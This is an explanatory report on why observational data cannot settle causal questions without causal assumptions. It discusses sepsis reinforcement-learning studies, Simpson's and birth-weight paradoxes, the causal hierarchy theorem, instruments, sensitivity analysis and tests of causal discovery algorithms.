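Hernán and colleagues group self-driving cars with games because physical laws govern the cars, and they expected that sophisticated prediction might "eventually" be enough for safe driving. Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the company began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing the total to 14 cities.

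Waymo's cars are an engineering success, but it is less clear that they were built without expertise. They combine learned networks with parts that people designed, such as detailed street maps, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the driving depends on each. The company does not even publish the size of its fleets, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026).

Physical laws also cover only part of driving. They determine how far a car travels after braking, but not whether a pedestrian will step into the road or another driver will give way. A driving simulator therefore needs a model of how people behave, for which nobody has exact laws. Recordings of traffic help, but they show only how other drivers reacted to what the car actually did. If the car had pulled out earlier, the driver behind might have slowed down or sounded the horn. A car company can try such manoeuvres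 on real roads, carefully and with a person ready to take over, so it is better able to learn the effects of different actions than a hospital that has only its records.

### Learning to treat sepsis from hospital records

Sepsis is a severe infection that damages the patient's organs. Doctors in intensive care treat it partly with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about the best doses. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to this problem in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They had no simulator, so their "AI Clinician" learned from the records of 17,083 admissions to intensive care.

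Komorowski and colleagues divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour periods and used 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to group the patients' conditions into a limited number of states. For each period the program could choose among 25 combinations of doses. It estimated from the records how patients in each state fared after each combination, then calculated which choices should lead to the best outcome, counting survival as 100 and death as −100. On records from 128 other hospitals, the researchers estimated that the program's choices were worth 84.5 points, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual choices.

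Like MuZero, the AI Clinician plans with a model learned from data. But if MuZero's model wrongly predicts that a move will win, MuZero plays the move, loses, and learns from the loss. Nobody tested the AI Clinician's recommended doses on patients, so the mistakes stayed in its model.

The estimate of 84.5 points also came from patients whom doctors had treated as they saw fit. Komorowski and colleagues used a method that gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles the program's recommendations. In its simplest form, each patient's weight is the product, over all decisions, of

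(probability that the program gives the recorded dose) / (probability that doctors give it)

If the program always recommends one dose, a single mismatch makes the weight zero. If doctors chose the recommended dose half the time, independently in each period, only one patient in 262,144 (2¹⁸) would match over all 18 periods. The two sets of records together contained about 96,000 admissions. Real doctors' decisions are not independent from one period to the next, so more patients match than this, but the estimate can still depend heavily on a few of them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) warns that such estimates may be unreliable when a program's choices differ greatly from those of doctors. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) discusses the problem in sepsis in detail. Three of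 the AI Clinician's five creators co-wrote that paper.

Komorowski and colleagues also found that patients died least often when their doses were close to the recommended ones, and more often the further the doses were from them. Confounding could produce this pattern even if the recommended doses were no better. A doctor who gives far more vasopressor than the program recommends may have noticed signs of deterioration that the 48 variables do not capture. The patient's condition would then explain both the high dose and the death. Komorowski and colleagues said that their program needed testing in clinical trials.

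Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, tested two newer programs that had learned from the same hospital's records. They changed each patient's level of lactate, which builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen, and left everything else the same. Guidelines call for more intensive treatment when lactate stays high, but one program reduced its recommended treatment by about 15 per cent at fairly high lactate levels.

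Their explanation is that doctors often withdraw vasopressors when they stop trying to save a dying patient and switch to comfort care. Such patients tend to have very high lactate, and the records do not label the switch, so a program that imitates the doctors may learn to treat the sickest patients less. This program looked better than the other on the usual measures, since it reproduced the doctors' doses much more closely and had a slightly higher estimated value.

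The second program, which did not see earlier doses and gave less weight to common treatment patterns, increased treatment by about 10 per cent as lactate rose. This agrees with the guidelines but does not prove that the program would save more lives. Ren and Liao could not check their explanation directly, since nothing in the records identified the patients in comfort care. They found the problem only because medical experts had already established how treatment should respond to lactate.

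The largest recent claim comes from OVISS, a 2025 study that used the records of more than 14,000 patients to learn when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor. It projected that following its program would reduce the odds of death by 19 per cent. If 300 of 1,000 patients would otherwise die, about 258 would die under the program. According to Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, randomised trials of drugs of this type point to a 5 per cent lower risk of death, or about 285 deaths, with a range of uncertainty from 261 to 312. The projection is therefore at the optimistic edge of what the trials found. The comparison is inexact because the trials did not test the program's timing, and some evidence suggests that timing matters.

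Murray and colleagues credit OVISS for testing its program on three separate sets of records, but the records omitted some important confounders, such as whether patients had received suitable antibiotics. An unrecorded factor associated with a 46 per cent difference in both the chance of getting vasopressin and the chance of dying could account for the entire projected benefit. The researchers also had to choose the program's goal, whereas in Go the rules define winning. They set a penalty of 20 points for a death and a reward of 1 point for each reduction in the dose of another drug, and Murray and colleagues point out that enough of these small rewards could outweigh a death.

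Researchers continue to publish studies of this kind. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines steroid doses and also uses one set of records for training and another for testing. A second set of records guards against patterns peculiar to one hospital, but not against habits that doctors everywhere share. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) recommends reporting a range instead of a single number for treatments that never appear in the records.

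### Epoetin and Watson

The same problem arises with the kidney patients in Hernán and colleagues' own example. Doctors prescribe epoetin to raise the level of haemoglobin, the substance that carries oxygen in the blood, and they raise the dose if a patient responds poorly. Sicker patients often respond poorly, so high doses may be associated with death even if the drug does no harm. Adjusting for haemoglobin is not a simple solution, because it confounds the effect of the next dose, which doctors choose after checking it, and also mediates the effect of the previous dose, since the drug works partly by changing it.

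Hernán and colleagues say that nobody can currently build a model from health records that reproduces what would happen to an individual patient under a different dose. They recommend a more modest aim than the AI Clinician's, in which epidemiologists compare average death rates under a few dosing strategies defined in advance, without trying to find the best treatment for everyone or explain the whole system. Statistical methods can handle variables that are both confounders and mediators, but only if the analyst knows which variables these are and has measurements of them.

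Hernán and colleagues' other example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. They cite a 2017 report by the medical news site STAT, which said in its headline that Watson was "nowhere close" to the revolution IBM had promised. In their view, such disappointments arguably came from trying to predict a poorly understood system without a sound way to combine experts' causal knowledge with data. But Watson is a poor example of data replacing experts, because cancer specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had trained it to make recommendations like their own. Its failure shows that adding experts is not enough if nobody can quickly find out whether their advice, or the system's, was right.

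## Why does more observational data not settle what causes what?

A doctor might hope that enough hospital records would show whether a drug works, even if nobody fully understands the disease. Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients. Half took a drug, and half have kidney damage.

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney damage | 800 patients, 20% died | 200 patients, 25% died |
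| No kidney damage | 200 patients, 4% died | 800 patients, 5% died |
| All patients | 1,000 patients, 16.8% died | 1,000 patients, 9% died |

Among patients with the same kidney condition, those who took the drug died less often than those who did not. Across all patients, those who took it died more often. Statisticians call this pattern *Simpson's paradox*. The right comparison depends on what caused the kidney damage.

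Perhaps the damage came first, and doctors gave the drug mainly to patients who had it. Kidney damage is then a confounder, and the analyst should adjust for it. Half of all patients have the damage, so the risk of death would be

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4 = 12 per cent if everyone took the drug

0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 5 = 15 per cent if nobody did

The drug lowers the risk by 3 percentage points.

Or perhaps doctors prescribed the drug without regard to anyone's health, and the drug itself damages the kidneys, raising the share of patients with damage from 20 to 80 per cent. Kidney damage is then a mediator, and adjusting for it leaves out the main way the drug kills people. The analyst should use the bottom row, where the drug raises the risk by 7.8 points.

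With 2,000 records, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −6.7 to 0.7 points for the first answer and from 4.9 to 10.7 for the second. A billion records in the same proportions would narrow both intervals to less than a hundredth of a point on either side of the estimate, but the hospital still would not know which answer was the drug's effect.

Dates would help, because a drug cannot have caused damage that was there before the patient took it. But dates would not show that the first answer is correct, since doctors may also have considered something nobody wrote down, such as how frail a patient looked.

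### What the records can identify

The records show only how often each combination of drug (A), kidney damage (Z) and death (Y) occurs. An analyst can break that frequency down in two ways:

Pr(A, Z, Y) = Pr(Z) × Pr(A | Z) × Pr(Y | A, Z)

Pr(A, Z, Y) = Pr(A) × Pr(Z | A) × Pr(Y | A, Z)

The first line follows the story in which the damage comes before the drug, and the second follows the one in which the drug comes first. Both lines are true of any table with these three variables, so no such table can rule out either story. Causal stories that produce the same frequencies in the recorded data are *observationally equivalent*.

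Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, give a formal definition. Let P be a full description of a possible world, including the outcome each person would have had under each treatment, and let P_obs be the part of it that records could show. A causal quantity g, such as an average effect, is *identifiable* within a set of possible worlds if, for any two worlds P₁ and P₂ in the set,

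P₁_obs = P₂_obs implies g(P₁) = g(P₂)

In the hospital's case, two possible worlds would produce the same records but have g values of −3 and 7.8, so the effect is not identifiable unless somebody rules one of them out. Identification concerns what we could learn from unlimited data. An identifiable effect may still be hard to estimate from a small dataset, but a larger one will help.

Researchers usually narrow the set of worlds with three assumptions:

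- No confounder is missing. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who got the treatment would have fared, on average, like the others under either treatment.
- Every kind of patient had some chance of getting each treatment.
- One person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome, and the treatment is the same thing for everyone. Vaccines often violate the first half of this, because they also protect the neighbours.

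If all three hold, the adjustment in the first story gives the causal effect. In general,

Pr(Yᵃ = 1) = Σ Pr(Y = 1 | A = a, Z = z) × Pr(Z = z)

where the sum runs over all values of the recorded characteristics Z. The computer scientist Judea Pearl also worked out rules, called the *do-calculus*, for more complicated cases. Given a causal graph, they find a formula for the effect whenever the graph and the observational data determine one.

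An analyst can check the second assumption, at least roughly, by looking for kinds of patients who all got the same treatment, but the records cannot test the first. Among patients with kidney damage, 20 per cent of those who took the drug died. Under the first assumption, the 200 who did not take it would also have died at a rate of 20 per cent if they had taken it. Since none of them did, the records cannot show whether this is true, and adding records of another million untreated patients would not help.

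Researchers can sometimes compare their observational records with an experiment, and a large disagreement can reveal hidden confounding. Agreement is weaker evidence that there is none. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) shows that, even with experimental data, there is no useful general test for whether hidden confounding is completely absent.

A 2016 competition shows how much causal estimates depend on these assumptions. The organisers simulated datasets under 77 scenarios, each with 4,802 children and 58 background variables, and asked statisticians to estimate the effect of low birth weight on IQ. Several methods came close to the true answer. But Hernán (2019) points out in *Spherical Cows in a Vacuum* that every scenario included all the confounders and no variables that would cause bias if adjusted for. In reality, low birth weight might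 only be a sign of some harmful event in the womb that also lowers IQ. If nobody had recorded that event, every method in the competition would have produced an estimate of an effect that does not exist.

Hernán thinks the organisers had little choice but to leave out variables that introduce bias. In general, these look the same in the data as variables that remove bias, so including them would have tested the contestants' knowledge of pregnancy instead of their methods. The competition therefore supports the view that computers can estimate causal effects very well once someone has chosen the right variables.

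### The causal hierarchy theorem

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three layers: what people observe, what would happen if they intervened, and what would have happened to particular people if they had acted differently. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the layers with an imaginary drug. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. The drug saves all of them and kills everyone else. Without it, 70 per cent of the resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive. Doctors give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant people have.

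- In the records, 74 per cent of treated patients survive and 32 per cent of untreated ones.
- If everyone took the drug, 25 per cent would survive, and if nobody did, 40 per cent would.
- Of the untreated patients who died, about 2 per cent would have lived if they had taken the drug.

The drug looks excellent in the hospital's records, although giving it to everyone would do great harm. Doctors were right to give it only to some patients, but their choices bias the comparison between treated and untreated patients. An analyst could correct this bias by adjusting for blood pressure, but only if the hospital had recorded it.

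Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps between the layers are almost universal. Their theorem is about *structural causal models*, which have unobserved background variables, a probability for each of their values, and a rule for each observed variable that sets its value from its causes. Two models agree on a layer if every question in it has the same answer under both. For a given model, a layer *collapses* to a lower one if every model that agrees with the given model on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher one. If the second layer collapsed to the first, correlations would settle every question about interventions.

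The *causal hierarchy theorem* concerns the space of all models with a given finite set of observed variables, where models that agree on all three layers count as one. It states that the models for which any layer collapses to a lower one have zero volume in this space (Lebesgue measure zero). A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the space therefore has zero probability of having a collapse.

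For the step from observing to intervening, the result is even stronger, because the second layer never collapses to the first. If the recorded variables are related to each other, there is always a rival model in which one hidden variable drives all of them and none affects any other. If they are unrelated, there is a rival in which real effects cancel out. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of the second case, which amounts to four equally common kinds of patient:

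| Kind of patient | Takes the treatment | Recovers if treated | Recovers if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If everyone took the treatment, three quarters of patients would recover, compared with half if nobody did. But in the records, half of the treated patients recover (kind 4 but not kind 1) and so do half of the untreated (kind 3 but not kind 2), so the treatment seems useless. A treatment that did nothing and was given by coin toss would produce the same records.

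Experiments leave a similar gap between the second and third layers. In an example from *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021), half of all patients recover only if treated, and the other half only if untreated. A perfect experiment would show a 50 per cent recovery rate with and without the treatment, the same result as if the treatment affected nobody and half of patients recovered regardless.

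Bareinboim and colleagues warn that the theorem is not a general impossibility result for causal inference. It concerns whole layers, so records and a few assumptions may still answer a particular question, and much of their paper explains how a causal graph makes this possible. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright uses the phrase "no causes in, no causes out" for the same idea, that causal conclusions require causal assumptions.

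Ibeling and Icard prove a version of the result that does not depend on any measure. This avoids the objection that "measure zero" may mean little in practice because nobody draws the real world at random from a space of models. They show that collapse is negligible in a topological sense, so no amount of data could confirm that a collapse had occurred. This holds even if researchers know the order in which all the variables take their values.

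Ibeling and Icard compare their result to the no-free-lunch theorem for prediction. But testing a forecast on new patients will reveal a bad assumption, while a bad causal assumption may fit more records of the same kind perfectly.

Many of the rival models are absurd. A model in which a single hidden variable determines a patient's age, smoking, blood pressure and death, and none of these affects the others, contradicts a great deal of biology. Researchers can reject it using knowledge from other sources, including earlier experiments. The theorem shows that they need such knowledge, but it does not establish how much they need or that all of it must come from experts. Algorithms that search for causal graphs, for example, rely on general assumptions that apply in any field.

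### Confidence in the wrong number

Suppose that a treatment has no effect, but because of a hidden confounder, 10.5 per cent of treated patients die, compared with 10 per cent of untreated patients. The table shows the typical result for different numbers of patients.

| Patients in each group | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 points | −2.2 to 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 points | 0.23 to 0.77 |
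| 10,000,000 | 0.5 points | 0.47 to 0.53 |

The true effect is zero, and only the smallest study's interval includes it. Readers of the two larger studies are therefore more likely to believe that the treatment kills people.

Ramos (2026) proves in *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding* that collecting more data can lead researchers to a false causal conclusion. He assumes that they cannot observe the true cause of an outcome but can observe other variables that it affects, as smoking affects who carries a lighter. As they measure more variables, they will eventually include one that the true cause affects. As they add more people to the sample, the probability that a standard test finds that variable related to the outcome approaches 1. Anyone who interprets that relationship as causal will then almost certainly name the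 wrong cause.

Each step of the proof is simple, and Ramos says that the underlying problem is well known. His main addition is to separate it from the bad habits usually blamed for false findings, such as running many tests and reporting only the ones that worked. The false findings he describes come from honest tests of real associations, so other researchers who repeat the study on similar data will probably confirm them.

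In *The Certainty Bound*, Pollanen (2026) measures how strongly a statistically significant result supports an effect by dividing the chance of such a result when the effect exists by the chance when it does not. A test that detects 80 per cent of real effects and gives false positives in 5 per cent of other cases has a ratio of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. If confounding persists as the dataset grows, nearly every test eventually becomes significant whether or not there is an effect. Both chances approach 100 per cent and the ratio falls to 1, so a significant result is no longer evidence of an effect. The argument applies only to a test's yes-or-no result. The size of an estimate is still informative, because a hidden confounder can explain a small effect more easily than a large one.

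A large biased dataset can still give a better estimate than a small unbiased one. The records above, with ten million patients per group, give an estimate that is off by 0.5 points. An experiment with 1,000 patients per group would typically be off by about 1.3 points, and would need about 7,000 per group to match the biased records. In practice, however, nobody knows whether the bias is 0.5 points or 5.

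*Constructing Confidence Intervals for Average Treatment Effects from Multiple Datasets* (2024) proposes combining a small dataset that researchers believe has no hidden confounding with a large one that may have some. In the paper's example, intensive care staff record everything important, while general practice staff may not. Treating intensive care records as complete is a judgement about hospitals, and it may be too generous. The sepsis records that Ren and Liao studied came from intensive care but did not show which patients had been switched to comfort care.

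### Why smoking seemed to protect small babies

Babies with a low birth weight die much more often than others, so birth weight is one of the best predictors of infant death. Babies of mothers who smoke are more likely to die overall, but in the 1960s Jacob Yerushalmy found that among low-birth-weight babies, those whose mothers smoked were less likely to die. According to *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality*, the death rates of smokers' and nonsmokers' babies cross at about 3,000 grams, and above that weight the smokers' babies die more often.

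Low birth weight usually means less than 2,500 grams. This example uses invented and exaggerated numbers to show how the paradox can arise. Out of every 10,000 babies, 200 have a serious birth defect that makes them small, whether or not the mother smokes. Of these, 20 per cent die if she does not smoke and 25 per cent if she does. Smoking also makes 1,000 otherwise healthy babies small, and 2 per cent of them die. The remaining babies have a normal weight, and smoking raises their risk of death from 0.5 to 0.75 per cent.

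| | Mother does not smoke | Mother smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Low birth weight | 200 babies, 40 died (20%) | 1,200 babies, 70 died (5.8%) |
| Normal birth weight | 9,800 babies, 49 died (0.5%) | 8,800 babies, 66 died (0.75%) |
| All babies | 10,000 babies, 89 died (0.89%) | 10,000 babies, 136 died (1.36%) |

Smoking increases the risk for every kind of baby in this example, but among small babies it seems to cut the risk by more than two thirds. This is because all of the non-smokers' small babies have a birth defect, compared with one in six of the smokers'. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele giving the same explanation. If a small baby's mother smoked, smoking is probably the reason it is small, but if she did not, there must be another reason, which may be much more dangerous.

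In the causal graph, smoking and the birth defect each have arrows to birth weight and to death. Birth weight is both a mediator and a collider, so holding it fixed creates an association between smoking and birth defects. Adjusting for birth weight in the table above gives a risk of death of 1.1 per cent for smokers' babies and 1.9 per cent for the others. The analyst would conclude that smoking lowers mortality by 0.8 percentage points, when it actually raises it by about 0.5.

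The comparison also does not measure what smoking does to small babies in particular. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collider stratification bias II* that associations of this kind do not describe a causal effect in any population, including the one the researchers studied.

An algorithm that predicts which babies will die should certainly use birth weight. Hernán and colleagues use the birth weight paradox to show what happens if the same algorithm chooses variables for estimating the effect of maternal smoking on infant death. It will look for variables associated with both smoking and death, and birth weight is strongly associated with both. They say an expert can readily see that birth weight is not a confounder, because smoking affects it.

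Researchers found similar crossings when they compared twins with single babies, older mothers with younger ones, and women with high blood pressure with other women, and they were still proposing explanations four decades after Yerushalmy's finding. One rival explanation counts every fetus still in the womb in a given week of pregnancy as at risk, instead of comparing only the babies born that week. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* deals with a version that matters to doctors now. Pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy, seems to protect babies once researchers separate out the part of its effect that comes from early birth. So experts can also adjust for the wrong variable. Researchers recognized the mistake because they knew why babies are small and had a method for working out the consequences,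 not because they had data on more births.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, several US institutions worked together on predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset, a network had an 86 per cent chance of giving a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, compared with 77 per cent for a conventional formula.

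Another program in the project learned rules that people could read, one of which was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule correctly described the records. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home patients whose low death rate depended on intensive care.

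Caruana distinguishes prediction from intervention in slides from a later talk (Caruana, 2022). The model is correct for a health insurer that wants to predict how many patients will die under their usual care. It needs repair before a hospital uses it to choose that care, because the hospital needs to know what would happen after an intervention.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew how to remove it. They still decided against using the networks on patients, because nobody could inspect them for similar patterns. For example, if doctors also gave pregnant women especially intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending pregnant women home. The researchers chose the less accurate formula, in which anyone could see the number attached to asthma and change it.

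Caruana and colleagues later fitted a new type of readable model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It predicted slightly better than the other methods they tried on that dataset, and it also linked asthma to lower risk. It did the same for a history of chest pain and for chronic lung disease. The researchers suspected that these patients also got faster or more intensive care, but said this needed investigation before anyone removed the patterns from the model. Experts can spot suspicious patterns in a readable model but may not know what caused them.

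Records from more hospitals with the same habits would not help. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gave the example of a hospital that gives a daily low-dose aspirin to every patient with a certain heart disease. If the staff follow the policy strictly, no patient with the disease goes without aspirin, so the records cannot show what would happen to one who did. This violates the second of the three assumptions above. Repairing such a model is also difficult. Raising the predicted risk for asthma would make its predictions for the hospital's existing patients worse, so the repair would look like a mistake on the usual test of accuracy.

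### Bounds, instruments and sensitivity analysis

Researchers who doubt that they have recorded every confounder can still learn something from observational data. One way is to calculate the full range of effects that the records allow. In the hospital with the kidney patients, 16.8 per cent of the treated half died, and nobody knows how many of the untreated half would have died with the drug. The share could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so if everyone took the drug, the risk would be between

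0.5 × 16.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 8.4 per cent

0.5 × 16.8 + 0.5 × 100 = 58.4 per cent

The same calculation for a world in which nobody took the drug gives between 4.5 and 54.5 per cent. The drug's effect must therefore lie between −46.1 and 53.9 percentage points. Researchers call an effect *partially identified* when the data limit it to a range like this.

This range requires no assumptions about confounders, and it contains both of the earlier answers. Without assumptions, a range like this is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, however many records there are. Extra knowledge can narrow it. If doctors were sure that the drug could not harm anyone, the range would be −46.1 to 0, but people learn that sort of fact from studying the drug.

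An *instrument* can narrow the range much more. This is something that influences who gets the treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. Suppose that patients see whichever of two doctors is on duty. The first doctor prescribes a drug to 70 per cent of patients and the second to 30 per cent. Of the first doctor's patients 13 per cent die, and of the second's 14 per cent. The first doctor's extra prescriptions reached 40 per cent of patients and lowered the death rate by 1 point, so the effect on those patients is

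(13 − 14) / (0.7 − 0.3) = −2.5 points

The analyst does not need to know why either doctor prescribes the drug or have data on how ill the patients were. An event or arrangement that assigns treatment almost by chance, like this rota, is called a *natural experiment*.

More data makes the estimate more precise. Its standard error is about 3.8 points with 1,000 patients per doctor, which is too large to be useful, and about 0.12 points with a million per doctor.

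The analyst must assume that sicker patients do not tend to arrive on one doctor's shift, and that the doctors differ in no other way that affects survival. If the first doctor also orders better tests, the analysis will attribute their benefit to the drug. The calculation also assumes that no patient would get the drug from the second doctor but not from the first. Without that assumption, the data usually give only a range for the drug's effect, and Stith and colleagues describe instruments as a standard case of partial identification. These assumptions are often easier to defend than the claim that the records contain every confounder, but defending them requires someone who knows how the hospital works.

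*Sensitivity analysis* asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. One common version calculates an *E-value*. In the first story about the kidney patients, the risk was 15 per cent without the drug and 12 per cent with it, a ratio of 1.25. The E-value is

1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25) ≈ 1.8

To explain the whole apparent benefit, a hidden factor would have to be about 1.8 times as common among the untreated patients and also make death about 1.8 times as likely, after adjustment for kidney damage. If its link to either treatment or death were weaker, the other link would have to be stronger. A doctor can judge whether such a factor is plausible, and severe frailty could easily be one. A billion records would make the estimate of the E-value more precise, but the value would still be 1.8.

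Observational data is much better at settling causal questions when the effect is large. In the 1950s, some statisticians suggested that a hidden trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and his co-authors replied in 1959 that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. To explain this, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could name one that was. This is probably the best example of observational data helping to settle a causal question in a complex system. It depended on both the size of the effect and the knowledge of people who had looked for alternative explanations and found none.

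Researchers can also choose a limit on hidden confounding in advance and calculate the range of effects possible within that limit. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) does this for studies of how long patients survive. In simulations with hidden confounders and between 500 and 5,000 patients, its 95 per cent confidence intervals for the ends of the range contained the true values about 95 per cent of the time, even with 500 patients. Given the limit, a few hundred records were therefore enough to estimate the range.

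Ramos objects that sensitivity analyses assume that no hidden confounder is responsible for the entire association. This seems wrong for the E-value, which measures how strong such a confounder would have to be. But he is right that the data cannot show whether one exists. An E-value of 1.8 is reassuring if researchers in the subject have already found and recorded all the strong causes, but worrying if they have only begun to look.

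## Can an algorithm find the confounders or the causal graph by itself?

The kidney patients' records fitted two explanations, and choosing between them required knowing whether the damage came before the drug. Software that could choose correctly would do the job that Hernán and colleagues reserve for experts. Some programs try to work out the whole causal graph from the data. Others adjust for thousands of recorded variables so that nobody has to pick out the confounders. A third kind learns to estimate effects by training on simulated datasets.

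### Searching for the graph

*Causal discovery* algorithms take a table of data and return a causal graph, or a set of possible ones. One of the oldest is PC, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It checks which variables are related, and which stop being related when it holds others fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it receives records of 2,000 people:

| | People | Lung cancer |
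|---|---|---|
| Smokers with a lighter | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Smokers without a lighter | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Nonsmokers with a lighter | 100 | 1 (1%) |
| Nonsmokers without a lighter | 900 | 9 (1%) |

PC starts by drawing a line between every pair of variables. It then removes a line if the two variables are unrelated, either in the whole table or among people who have the same value of the third variable. Overall, 9 per cent of people with lighters have cancer, compared with 2.6 per cent of people without them. But the two rates are equal among smokers and also among nonsmokers, so PC removes the line between lighters and cancer. The lines from smoking to lighters and from smoking to cancer remain.

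PC then tries to turn the lines into arrows. If lighters and cancer both caused smoking, smoking would be a collider, and holding it fixed would create an association between them instead of removing one. PC can therefore reject that graph, but three others fit:

- lighter ← smoking → cancer
- lighter → smoking → cancer
- lighter ← smoking ← cancer

All three graphs produce the same pattern of related and unrelated variables, so the PC algorithm cannot choose between them, even with two billion records. A person can choose easily, because lung cancer does not make people take up smoking decades earlier, and buying a lighter rarely makes anyone start.

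PC does better when there is a collider. In the earlier example of the gene variant, smoking and heart disease, the variant and smoking are unrelated in the whole population but related among patients with heart disease. The only graph of the three variables that fits this pattern has arrows from the variant and from smoking to heart disease, so PC would find it without knowledge of cardiology.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that another causal model, one with hidden causes, always fits the records too. The PC algorithm rules out such models by assuming that no unrecorded variable causes two of the recorded ones. It also assumes *faithfulness*, meaning that variables are unrelated only because of the graph's structure, never because two effects cancel out.

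Suppose a drug prevents two deaths per hundred patients by lowering blood pressure and causes two by damaging the kidneys, and nobody recorded blood pressure. The drug and death are then statistically unrelated, so PC removes the line between them. They become related when kidney damage is held fixed, so PC treats kidney damage as a collider and draws an arrow from death to kidney damage.

Exact cancellation is unlikely, but a near-cancellation looks the same in a limited dataset. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proofs that a stronger form of faithfulness, needed when data are limited, fails for a large share of possible models. One wrong decision about a line in PC's graph can also cause errors elsewhere in it. And some systems cancel effects by design. A good thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees in any weather, so the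 records may show no relation between the heating and the temperature.

### Tests on real interventions

Researchers usually test these algorithms on simulated data, which often satisfy the algorithms' assumptions. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two real machines built as a harder test. One is a small wind tunnel with fans, barometers and a hatch. The other is a light tunnel with a coloured light source, rotating polarisers and sensors. A computer can set most of the variables and measure the rest. The builders used physics and randomised experiments to establish which variables affect which.

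Two algorithms recovered the strong, straight-line effects of the light source on the sensors. Both struggled with the curved effect of the polarisers and with some weak additional lights. On the wind tunnel, a third algorithm did about as well as random guessing, although it was designed for data of this kind, measured over time. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), which uses one of the chambers to test related methods, argues that only a failure there is informative. A method that fails on such a simple machine will probably fail elsewhere, but success there is little evidence that it would work in a hospital.

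Biology offers tests on a much larger scale. With the gene-editing tool CRISPR, biologists can turn down one gene at a time and measure the activity of other genes in the same cell. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) used data from two such experiments, each with about 160,000 cells, targeting 622 and 383 genes. Nobody knows the true network of influences between these genes, so the researchers held back a fifth of the cells to check each algorithm's graph. If a graph has an arrow from gene A to gene B, turning down A should change the activity of B. They measured the average size of these changes, and how often turning down a gene changed another that the graph did not connect to it.

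Algorithms that used data from the interventions did no better than those that used only untouched cells, although in theory interventions should rule out many rival graphs. Two of the best performers were not based on causal theory. One picks the genes that best predict each gene's activity, and the other relies on how much each gene's activity varies. For most algorithms that used only untouched cells, adding more cells made no significant difference.

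The same group then organised a contest, which Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2023) report in *The CausalBench challenge*. The winners did much better than the earlier algorithms, and many contestants had never worked on gene networks or even in biology. This is good evidence that experiments can make up for a lack of expertise. BetterBoost, one of the leading entries, ranks a pair of genes mainly by whether turning down the first changed the second in the training cells, and uses prediction when no such experiment exists. This is closer to reading experimental results than to discovering causes in observational data. The contest's scores also don't distinguish direct effects from those that pass through other genes.

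Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, tested six methods, including the simplest version of this idea, which compares a gene's average activity with and without the intervention. On simulated networks of 10 genes, two causal discovery algorithms beat it, scoring 0.92 and 0.90 against 0.80, where 1 is perfect. On networks of 40 genes with realistic measurement noise, the simple comparison did best. It also scored highest on real melanoma cells, but the scoring there favoured it, because the scores depended on how much genes changed after an intervention, which is what the method ranks them by. The methods also disagreed with each other, which is stronger evidence of a problem. For the full set of 221 genes, no two of their networks overlapped by more than 4.8 per cent.

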